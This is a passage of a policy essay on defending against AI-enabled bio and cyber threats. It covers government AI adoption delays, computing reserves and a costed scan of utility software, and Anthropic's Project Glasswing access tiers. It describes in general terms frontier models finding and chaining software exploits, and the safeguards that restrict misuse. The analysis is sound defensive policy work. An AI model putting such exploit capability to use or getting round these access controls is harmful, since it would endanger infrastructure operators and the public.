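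Medicines are slower, so broad ones are the most useful to prepare. Sandberg suggests developing universal vaccines that work against a whole class of pathogens, especially where researchers are making some of those pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Buterin wants a vaccine to be widely available within a month of a pandemic's start. He prefers nasal-spray vaccines that many local factories can make.

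Governments put money into some of this in 2025 and 2026, though much of it was for general animal and human health:

- Australia gave its science agency an extra A$387.4 million (about US$252 million) in its latest budget and began building a new wing at its national disease laboratory. Xinhua's *Australia begins upgrading disease preparedness center to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) reported that the first stage should open in 2029.
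- A £54 million British research programme will include vaccines for livestock and work on antibiotic resistance, according to FarmingUK's *UK backs £54m biosecurity research drive to tackle livestock diseases* (2026).
- The US Department of Homeland Security is running a contest worth nearly $1 million for algorithms that can identify known and unknown biological threats. In November 2026 it chose eight finalists and gave them up to $10,000 each, according to a notice republished by Newsroom America.

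Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* that the department also plans large investments in disease surveillance, including more test sites. Balvi, a private fund that Buterin's essay describes, pays for air-quality equipment, vaccines and rapid tests on condition that the work is open source. The fund started with an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency.

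These programmes have budgets but few results so far, and most of the work would still be unfinished if an attack came in 2027. The Australian wing is three years from opening, and the American contest has no winner yet. The DNA policy is further along, but according to Wang, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to make it work, has not received enough money to do so. There is no comparable government programme here for protective equipment. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that American health agencies say they need much more money to prepare for emergencies.

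### Bringing a useful AI application forward

Some protective AI applications could arrive much sooner with a little help. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small change in timing can be valuable because it may change which abilities arrive first. Suppose AI becomes able to disguise dangerous DNA sequences in month 12, and screening software that can recognise them arrives in month 14. Speeding up the software by three months would make it available in month 11, one month before the threat.

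They describe four ways to do it. The first is to supply data and a way to score results. For DNA screening, scientists could assemble examples of disguised and harmless sequences under tight security and test how many of each the software identified correctly. Developers could then train models on the data and compare their progress.

Another way is to build tools around an existing model so that it does a particular job better, for example by connecting it to a sequence database. These tools quickly become outdated, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think building them can still be worthwhile if they help during a critical period.

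Third, governments, AI companies and donors could reserve computing power for protective work before an emergency. As AI does more of the research itself, progress on an application will depend increasingly on the computing power it gets. Finally, funders can remove obstacles that have nothing to do with the model, such as a confusing interface or a laboratory's reluctance to share private orders. Preparing institutions to use the tool also shortens adoption lag.

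NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an early protective tool, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. It adds a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins without damaging their function, so that DNA suppliers can be more confident about what they are making. The tool is still a proof of concept, and it would do little against someone who designs a protein with an open-weight model and leaves the mark out.

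Funding a defensive tool may achieve nothing if companies would have built it anyway or if the next AI model makes it trivial to build. In their *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore recommend work that markets neglect or that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. They prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones, partly because one funder can get a useful tool built without consensus, while a delay fails if any capable developer ignores it. A later section examines whether such work also hastens dangerous AI.

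### Can anyone recognise a defence in advance?

Michael Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are defensive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. Many analysts feared that the shield, which looked purely defensive, would make nuclear war more likely, because a country safe from retaliation could strike first. Even vaccines can help an attacker who gives them to his own side and denies them to the other.

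The history of the idea supports him. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because they might reduce many other dangers. Buterin's essays treat both as major threats. If two thoughtful supporters of protective technology disagree that much, a government official is unlikely to choose between grant applications more reliably by intuition.

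Buterin accepts that the categories have unclear boundaries but says that freedom and equality do too, and people still find those concepts useful. This reply is inadequate because a wrong classification could fund a weapon. Sandberg gives a better answer. He agrees that some effects are unpredictable, but thinks people can judge a technology fairly well when its risks follow from its basic design, when it improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough to watch. Technologies that act directly on the problem are also easier to judge, while general-purpose ones are the hardest. By these standards, installing an air filter or rewriting software in a memory-safe language is a reasonable bet now, but building a system to monitor the whole population is not.

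Nielsen thinks the answer is often clear for existing technologies such as flame-retardant building materials, but he worries most about the long-term effects of new ones. He recommends repeated reviews by independent people with different views. For a flaw scanner, reviewers would need to know who has it, how many of the flaws it finds get fixed, and how soon attackers will have something as good. If users are not installing the fixes, a funder could pay for installation before paying for a better scanner.

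## Can governments adopt AI fast enough?

Even a well-chosen defence helps only once an institution uses it, and governments are usually slow to start. In April 2025, Vaintrob made the fullest case for speeding up government adoption. She cited evidence that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that public-sector professionals used AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that deal with hospitals, banks and water.

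She expected the gap between government and business to widen. A company that uses AI well gains money and experience, and both make the next tool easier to adopt. AI progress may also speed up, in which case an agency that always runs year-old models would fall further behind in what its tools can do.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses reported by federal agencies in 2025, up from 710 in 2023. The number of agencies reporting any rose from 21 to 41. Most of the growth came from large agencies, and five of them accounted for over half of all uses.

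| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses in 2024 | Average uses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 15,000 employees) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

These counts are a weak guide to defensive capacity. Agencies report their own uses, and some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI. The Department of Defense and some intelligence agencies do not have to report, so the figures leave out the part of government that Vaintrob found was buying the most AI. Of the projects whose stage Brookings could determine, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. Its examples mostly involve benefit payments, medical care and law enforcement, and an agency can get much better at all of these without becoming harder to hack.

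### Where the time goes

Most of the causes of delay that Vaintrob lists predate AI. Skilled people are scarce, partly because the private sector pays more. In one analysis she cites, advertised salaries there averaged about 50% higher. Officials also have little reason to take risks, since someone who tries a new tool is blamed if it fails and gets little credit if it saves money. Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies. Several who had turned a pilot into a working programme said it mattered that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment.

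Buying the tool is slow as well. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year does, so an agency has to guess what AI it will want. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year. If that continues, the cost will fall about 47-fold between the first budget draft and the first day the agency can spend the money. Congress created a more flexible source of funding, the Technology Modernization Fund, which has put $51 million into AI-related projects. But agencies complain that applying is difficult, and the fund recently shut for two months because its legal authority had lapsed.

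An agency that can afford an AI tool must still get it approved. Cloud services go through a security review called FedRAMP, and an agency's own system needs an authorisation to operate, which officials grant after assessing the system at a single point in time. A major change usually requires another assessment. This made sense for software that changed every few years, but AI models change much faster. Vaintrob cites the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies. It reportedly wanted the popular programming tool Cursor but chose another because Cursor's maker had no plans to go through FedRAMP.

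Old computer systems, scattered data, and laws written for other purposes also add to the work of adopting AI. If an agency wants to survey the public about a new AI service, the Paperwork Reduction Act may require approval that takes six to nine months. Some approval processes are improving. FedRAMP 20x, a revised process for approving cloud products, is meant to be faster, partly because it no longer requires an agency to sponsor each product.

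### The danger of a late rush

Vaintrob argues that governments should start adopting AI before a crisis, most directly because training staff and updating sensitive systems take time. She also worries about democratic control, because officials who do not understand AI cannot properly oversee the companies that sell it or the parts of government that use it most.

Her third reason is that slow adoption, often defended as cautious, makes reckless adoption more likely later. Pressure to automate builds until a conspicuous failure or a change of political priorities sets off a rush, and agencies skip tests and buy whatever is available. By then the models are more capable and more dangerous to deploy badly, and there may be fewer companies to buy from. An agency that starts early can make its mistakes with weaker systems.

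She also sees risks in faster adoption. Officials who get used to AI may stop noticing its risks, and government demand may encourage a race (discussed in a later section). She therefore recommends a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow and would stay in place during an emergency, since agencies drop burdensome ones when they are short of time.

Federal rules require agencies to report how they test and monitor "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for an important decision. Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025. Agencies may have run tests without reporting them, so the figure does not prove that the systems are unsafe. But an agency that cannot complete its safety reporting in an ordinary year will probably not do better during an attack.

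### Hiring people and losing them

Brookings found that about 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The Biden administration tried to raise the number with a hiring drive after an October 2023 executive order. Officials expected it to bring in about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. Listings asking for AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024. About a third of AI listings used faster hiring procedures, twice the share for other technical jobs.

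The Trump administration then cut the federal workforce in early 2025. New federal employees serve a probationary period, up to three years in some agencies, during which managers can dismiss them more easily. Many of the AI specialists had been in their jobs for less than a year, so cuts aimed at the employees who were easiest to dismiss may have affected them disproportionately. Brookings could not determine how many left. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, a monthly rate less than half that of AI listings in 2024.

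The administration's answer is the US Tech Force, which brings in technologists from industry and elsewhere for two years. Participating agencies include Energy, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, according to OPM, the government's personnel office. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) praised the administration's "bold steps" but called on Congress to fund the Tech Force. He cited pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules, which can force a recruit to sell shares in a former employer, as obstacles to recruiting. He proposed a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time Tech Force Reserve.

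Two-year terms are a reasonable way to attract people who would never make a career in government, but they leave little time for useful work. If a recruit needs six months to learn an agency's systems, a quarter of the term is gone before that work starts, and the agency loses the recruit's knowledge when the term ends. Brookings therefore recommends that agencies also employ permanent technologists, with promotion prospects good enough to keep them.

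Permanent staff also matter when contractors do the work. Agencies had built about half of the AI projects not yet in use on their own, while contractors were involved in 72% of those in full use. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on in-house staff because agencies have more of them, or that agencies may be able to build prototypes but not finished systems. Either way, someone in government has to know whether the contractor's product works.

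A standing technical team helps a government put a new AI model to use. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and its American counterpart, CAISI, was reportedly testing the same model in April. Both already had staff to test new models, so they had a use for this one when it arrived. But testing a model is a much narrower job than repairing a government's software, and neither institute can do those repairs for everyone else.

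### Two delays at CISA

CISA, which also helps protect federal networks, is a good test of how quickly a government can adopt a defensive tool. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations in early April 2026. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA was not one of them, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was already using the model. CISA received full access around 10 June, about two months after the first private partners, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

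Politics probably explains much of that wait. In February, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that stopped the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and a judge blocked the declaration in March. In mid-April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was still discussing terms on which agencies might use the model.

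Technology chiefs at other agencies had similar trouble. In Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), one unnamed source described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic, and several blamed the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director for telling them nothing, though another said the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. Anthropic held its own briefings for agency technology chiefs in early May.

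This kind of delay does not fit Vaintrob's list of causes very well. Most of them involve agencies struggling to buy, install or staff a new tool. CISA has some of those problems too, but better pay and faster procurement would not have settled a dispute between the Pentagon and a supplier.

CISA waited about nine weeks for access to Mythos, then took less than four weeks to start using it. On 17 June, a week after CISA got the model, the White House had still not set clear rules for how the agency should use it. By 6 July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team was scanning government code with Mythos and had found a large number of flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

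CISA's adoption lag may have been longer than 13 weeks, because a flaw scanner is not in effective use until someone fixes what it finds. Reuters (via Insurance Journal) could not establish how much code CISA had scanned or how serious the flaws were. A source told Washington Technology that access was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check each flaw and decide what to do about it.

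The wait still used up valuable time. CISA spent roughly half of the four-month adaptation buffer without the model.

CISA has also lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and nobody has replaced the chief AI officer who left that year, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's next budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more employees, a quarter of the staff, while the agency's acting director told employees it would hire more than 300. If both plans went ahead in full, CISA would lose more than 450 people overall. Some experts doubted that CISA protected infrastructure well even before the cuts, so restoring the old staffing levels might not be enough.

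The NSA, by contrast, reportedly had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. An agency that borrows the people who built a tool can skip much of the learning, but it also becomes more dependent on the supplier, a problem discussed in a later section.

Early access did not protect the NSA from interruption. In mid-June, the government used export controls to effectively ban Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 model, and parts of the NSA lost access to it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency that plans its defences around a single model needs to be able to operate without it.

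While they waited for Mythos, some technology chiefs sensibly worked with companies to install patches faster, hear about new flaws sooner and automate more of the repairs. This work didn't require Mythos and would make it more useful if they got it.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It reflected a growing view in the White House that they were moving too slowly, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers, and also required them to start a training curriculum. It gave other officials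 90 days to plan for more computing power.

In a memorandum, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers. He also told officials to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a group of experts from outside government who could help when needed. The memorandum does not specify how many people the reserve should have, what it would pay them or whether they would get security clearances in advance.

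The 120 days ended on 3 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. Even if every agency met its deadline, the new procedures came too late for that model, though they may help with the next one. The memorandum also focuses on military and intelligence agencies, which were already the heaviest users of AI. The NSA had Mythos Preview two months before CISA did. Trump's order does much less for the civilian agencies that would have to help a water utility or a hospital.

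The timetable could also leave an agency ready to buy AI models before it had an agreed way to test them, a mild version of the rush that Vaintrob warned about. The agencies' standard methods for testing AI were due on the same day as the faster buying procedures, but only as drafts for White House officials to review.

Outside observers disagree about whether policy is becoming more cautious. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) finds a more careful approach in the memorandum and in an executive order on AI security issued three days earlier. That order encourages companies to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release. Both may be partly right, since the government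 could become more careful about what companies release while becoming less careful about what its own agencies use.

In one clause, Trump told agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company could switch off an AI system they depend on. Less than three weeks later, in June, parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 because of limits the White House itself had imposed.

### Keeping help ready outside government

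Vaintrob recommends preparing in case none of this works well enough. One of her contingency plans is for a government that stays too weak or slow to respond at all, so that other institutions have to do part of its job. Independent auditors could test AI models, countries such as Britain or the Netherlands could build their own oversight bodies, and safety researchers could work directly with AI companies.

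The other plan is for a government that ignores AI until a crisis and then adopts it in a hurry. Experts would form standby teams that agencies could borrow at short notice through secondment, working for the government temporarily while still employed elsewhere. Outside groups would also prepare tools, training courses and instructions for installing AI quickly without skipping the most important checks. They would keep testing commercial products so that officials could quickly find out which ones worked.

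One objection is that the government would still have to adopt what outsiders build. Much of the delay comes from approvals, procurement and training, all of which would remain after a private laboratory finished a tool. Adopting it during a crisis might take as long as building something inside government.

Slow government adoption is a strong objection to supplying AI tools. It is a weaker objection to supplying people, because a seconded expert can use software the agency already owns, and it hardly applies to services delivered directly to those who need protection. For example, the Water Watch Center pays for monitoring of rural water utilities, and no federal agency has to install anything. How much the objection matters therefore depends on which steps remain when the crisis starts and how many of them the government can complete beforehand.

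| Prepared outside government | Left to do in the crisis | What an agency could do earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Standby team | Clear the members, sign agreements, give them accounts | Clear members in advance and have them work there a few days a year |
| Defensive AI tool | Buy it, approve its security, train staff | Approve it now and run it on one real system |
| Independent test results | Find and read them | Agree on which testers to trust |
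| Direct help for utilities | Very little | Share warnings about attacks with the people providing it |

Everything in the last column requires some government cooperation before the crisis, so Vaintrob's second plan still depends on the government preparing. But it requires much less than full adoption. An agency that could not hire 50 AI engineers in a year might still manage to get security clearances for 50 outsiders and sign agreements with their employers.

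Mahmood's proposal for a part-time reserve would answer the objection better than a list of volunteers, because people who already work in an agency for part of the year know its systems and have accounts on them. Trump's Strategic Reserve could take either form. An agency could find out which kind it has by running an unannounced drill and timing how long the first outside expert takes to log in after being called.

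## What would public computing power add?

An agency with skilled staff and an approved AI tool still needs chips to run it. A flaw scanner runs many copies of an AI model, each of which reads a piece of code, suggests possible flaws and tries to trigger them. Once engineers have written a repair, other copies test whether it works and whether it breaks anything else. Copies that watch a network for intruders have to run day and night. Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the cost rises with the number of copies and the hours they run.

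Defenders would need the most computing power when it is hardest to get. If a new model makes thousands of old flaws easy to find, banks, hospitals and software companies will all want to search their systems in the same week, while other customers are still using the same chips. Chips were scarce in 2026 even without such an emergency. In the spring, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to open until August or September.

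The shortage affected American spy agencies too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that the CIA and the NSA could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the agencies had not set aside enough money for data centres that could power and cool these chips. The White House approved a $9 billion request, which Congress still had to pass, and moved $800 million from other uses to buy capacity sooner. Even with the money, expansion would take time, because classified data centres are physically separate and companies cannot quickly convert ordinary ones.

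Officials also worried about sharing a supplier with private defenders. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, partly because it reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the worry was reasonable, because the company had suffered outages and sometimes rationed Claude at peak hours.

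### The cost of scanning 1,000 utilities

Suppose a government scans the software of 1,000 small utilities every month for a year. The chip price below is a published one, and the rest are assumptions:

- Each utility uses ten programs or devices, and the manufacturers provide the code.
- Scanning one program and re-checking its earlier repairs takes ten hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, running an open-weight model.
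- A B200 rents for $9.52 an hour, the price on 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).
- The scans produce 40 reports per utility per year, and a person needs three hours to check each one.
- 60% of the reports lead to a repair, which takes ten hours to install and test at the utility. (Anthropic's reviewers upheld a similar share of its model's serious ratings.)
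- Staff cost $100 an hour and work 1,800 hours a year.

One monthly scan of one utility then costs $952. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on computing when they had GLM-5.3 turn Firefox's published fixes into an attack. The fixes narrowed the search, which made the job easier, but Firefox is also much bigger than the software in a pump controller.

Over the year, the scans use 1.2 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 137 GPUs continuously, and cost $11.4 million. Staff need 120,000 hours to check reports and 240,000 to install repairs. This work requires 200 full-time people and costs $36 million.

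Many utilities use the same products, so scanning each utility separately is wasteful. If the 1,000 utilities use only 500 products between them, the government can scan each product once a month and check each report once. Computing then costs less than $0.6 million. Staff costs fall only to $24.6 million because somebody still has to install every repair at every utility.

Cost also depends on the model. In AISI's comparison of hacking tasks, the closed model cost about 45 times as much as the open-weight one. The last two rows apply that ratio to the example.

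| How the government scans | Computing per year | Staff per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each utility separately, open-weight model | $11.4 million | $36 million |
| Each product once, open-weight model | $0.6 million | $24.6 million |
| Each product once, closed model | $25.5 million | $24.6 million |
| Each utility separately, closed model | $510 million | $36 million |

With the cheap model, staff is a tighter limit than computing. Computing is much the tighter limit only if the government scans every utility separately with the expensive model, which it can avoid by scanning shared products once. Installing repairs has no similar shortcut. The government can also rent 137 chips by the hour, but with technical staff in short supply, it would struggle to find 200 people who can safely update a pump controller.

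The least certain assumption is that a scan takes ten hours. Computing would cost as much as staff if a scan took about 32 hours in the first row of the table, or about 430 hours in the second. Prices are also uncertain. In October, renting the older H100 chip cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but $3.53 in a typical advertisement, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

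The example leaves out network monitoring, which a government cannot share between utilities in the same way. If one chip could cover ten utilities, monitoring would need 100 more chips and cost $8.3 million a year.

A crisis would raise the number of chips needed at once more than the yearly cost. The government would need about 600 chips to scan all 1,000 utilities separately within a week, and almost 30,000 to do the same for every community water system in the United States. Scanning each shared product only once would cut the 600 to 30, so a list of which utilities use which products could save more computing than a new data centre would supply.

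### What governments already run

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024 to give researchers and teachers computing power, data and models. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators who used it in its first two and a half years. NSF has now awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which will run the website, help users and coordinate suppliers. Companies donate much of the computing. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. One part of the programme, NAIRR Secure, is meant to protect sensitive research data such as medical records, not to support work on defensive AI.

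The Genesis Mission is much bigger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, using the Department of Energy's supercomputers. By July 2026 it had more than $5 billion in federal commitments, over 15 agencies and 278 selected projects, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Together, the supercomputers can perform more than 4,000 billion billion low-precision calculations a second, according to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026). Some of the money may not be new. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found that the department was presenting earlier funding as Genesis funding.

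Genesis does pay for some defensive research. The Department of Homeland Security wants AI tools that can examine old and third-party software in critical infrastructure, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T announces new Genesis Mission challenges*. NIST, the US standards agency, is developing AI agents that detect and fix cyberthreats to power, water, telecommunications, banking and health care. NIST announced the two-year project in August 2026, so utilities may not see the results until 2028. The mission's shared computing platform is already open to 342 organisations, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), but these are laboratories, universities and companies doing research.

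Britain's AI Research Resource has two main sites. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,444 H100 chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), and Cambridge has a smaller cluster that researchers and start-ups use for free. In an answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Narayan promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. AISI uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced AI, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). This research is useful to defenders, but it does not repair software.

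The European Union has 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with €2.6 billion committed, according to Agence Europe's *Six new AI factories added to Europe’s artificial intelligence development network* (2025). These supercomputing centres have support staff and serve start-ups, small businesses and researchers. ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites* lists defence, cars and farming among the industries they should help. Larger "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money, will also be open to public authorities. The ERA Portal Austria (2026) expects the EU to choose the builders by early 2027.

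Governments built all of these programmes for science, teaching or industry, and none appears to reserve machine time for defending infrastructure in an emergency. They have enough chips for the 1,000 utilities in the example, which would need about a tenth of Isambard-AI even if an H100 does only a quarter of a B200's work. Britain already makes awards of a similar size. Companies backed by its Sovereign AI fund can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Defenders mainly lack an agreement that lets them use such machines at short notice.

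### Reserving computing power without buying it

The United States has already drafted such an agreement. In 2020, public and private computing centres lent machines to scientists studying COVID-19. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) used that experience to design a reserve for national crises. NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research, describes standby resources with access rules approved in advance. Officials reported on a tabletop exercise in December 2024 and held a workshop in March 2025, but these steps fall well short of a working reserve. Lending the machines in 2020 also delayed other scientific projects, as OODA Loop noted.

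A government can instead reserve capacity in a company's data centre. The European gigafactories will partly work this way. The EU's supercomputing body and several member states will buy time on machines that private groups build and run, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). But keeping 600 B200 chips idle for emergencies would cost $50 million a year at November's price, while the one-week scan that needs them would use less than $1 million of computing.

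A priority contract avoids most of that waste. The government pays a company a smaller standing fee, and the company rents its chips to other customers until the government calls for them. SCSP, an American think tank, has publicised a proposal to do this for the military, modelled on the reserve fleet of commercial aircraft that the Pentagon can call on in a crisis. Officials would inspect and certify the data centres in peacetime. The proposal is meant for a war with China and includes classified work, so a version for water utilities could be simpler.

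Without a contract, a government might use emergency powers to get computing power. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president buy GPUs ahead of other customers to build a public cloud. This power could also help in an emergency, but it does not increase the supply of chips. Taking chips from a cloud company may deprive a hospital's security contractor of them, so officials would need to know who relies on the chips before signing the order.

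Companies can also donate credits, as Anthropic has done for some defenders. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner support for Genesis, including computing credits and access to models. Credits can arrive quickly and cost the government nothing, but the donor chooses how much to give and for what purpose. For example, Anthropic's contribution to the NAIRR pilot was access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

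| Arrangement | Speed in a crisis | Cost to the government | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machines | Fast if already built, otherwise too slow | High, whether or not anyone uses them | Strong, except over closed models |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Fast | High if the chips stay idle | Set by the contract |
| Priority contract | Fast if both sides have practised | A standing fee, then the price of use | Strong only after the call |
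| Emergency order | Uncertain | Little until used | Strong, at other customers' expense |
| Donated credits | Fast if the donor agrees | None | Mostly the donor's |

Lehane (2026), writing to Congress for OpenAI, asked for something closer to ownership, with a dedicated supply of chips, data centres and operators under government control. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, but the comparison is weak because computing time, unlike oil, can't be stored. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since the government would need models to run on those chips. A large public order would increase demand for chips, and a later section considers whether that speeds up dangerous AI.

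### Do chips go out of date too quickly?

One objection to public ownership is that the hardware will soon be obsolete. Nvidia usually releases a new chip every year, and the spy agencies' trouble with ChatGPT shows that older data centres cannot always run the newest models. Building also takes time. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, Isambard-AI's design was finalised in early 2024, and the full system had its first regular users in August 2025. That was fast for a public project, but it took far longer than the four-month adaptation buffer of 2026.

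However, old chips have kept their value better than many people expected. In November 2026, Nvidia's finance chief said customers were renewing leases on chips from the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview also runs on the generation before Grace Blackwell, though less efficiently. A five-year-old machine may therefore still be good for re-checking repairs, even if it is a poor choice for running the newest model.

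The stronger objection is that access to the best model matters more than ownership of chips. A new government data centre would not have shortened CISA's nine-week wait for Mythos Preview, because the delay had nothing to do with hardware. Model access and publicly owned chips can work together, though. Lehane gives the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer, but still needed OpenAI to provide the model.

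Public computing power is most valuable when an agency loses that permission. After parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, an agency with its own chips could have switched to an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw, though it would have been some months behind the best closed models. An agency could run the same model on rented chips, so ownership matters mainly for classified work and for times when nobody will rent to it. For the 1,000 utilities, a priority contract would probably be enough, and the money saved by going without a supercomputer could pay people to install the repairs.

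## What happened when defenders got a frontier model first?

Chips help defenders only if they have a good model to run on them. The largest known trial of differential access is Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic wrote that the project's model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company hoped the organisations behind widely used software could repair their worst flaws before attackers got similar models.

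Anthropic gave three examples of what the model could do. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

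### Who got the model

Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. However, the project soon ran short of people rather than computing.

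Few of the first partners were in power, water or health care. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them from these industries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a six-person water utility would affect far fewer, but an attack on the company that makes its pump controllers might affect that many. A later section discusses whether Anthropic chose its partners fairly.

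The new partners had about two months before GLM-5.3 came out in August, half as long as the first group had. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) described a way to help more defenders without letting them give the model instructions. A security product runs the model in the background and shows the customer only a particular result, such as a list of suggested patches, so the customer cannot ask for an attack instead.

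On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other programme for security professionals. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes the three levels of access that resulted:

- **Defense Access** is for people who investigate incidents, study malicious software or check flaws. Infrastructure operators of any size can apply, including municipal utilities.
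- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that carry out authorised test attacks. The model still refuses to deploy ransomware or damage physical systems.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions and covers tests of systems such as power grids and telephone networks. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move to this level.

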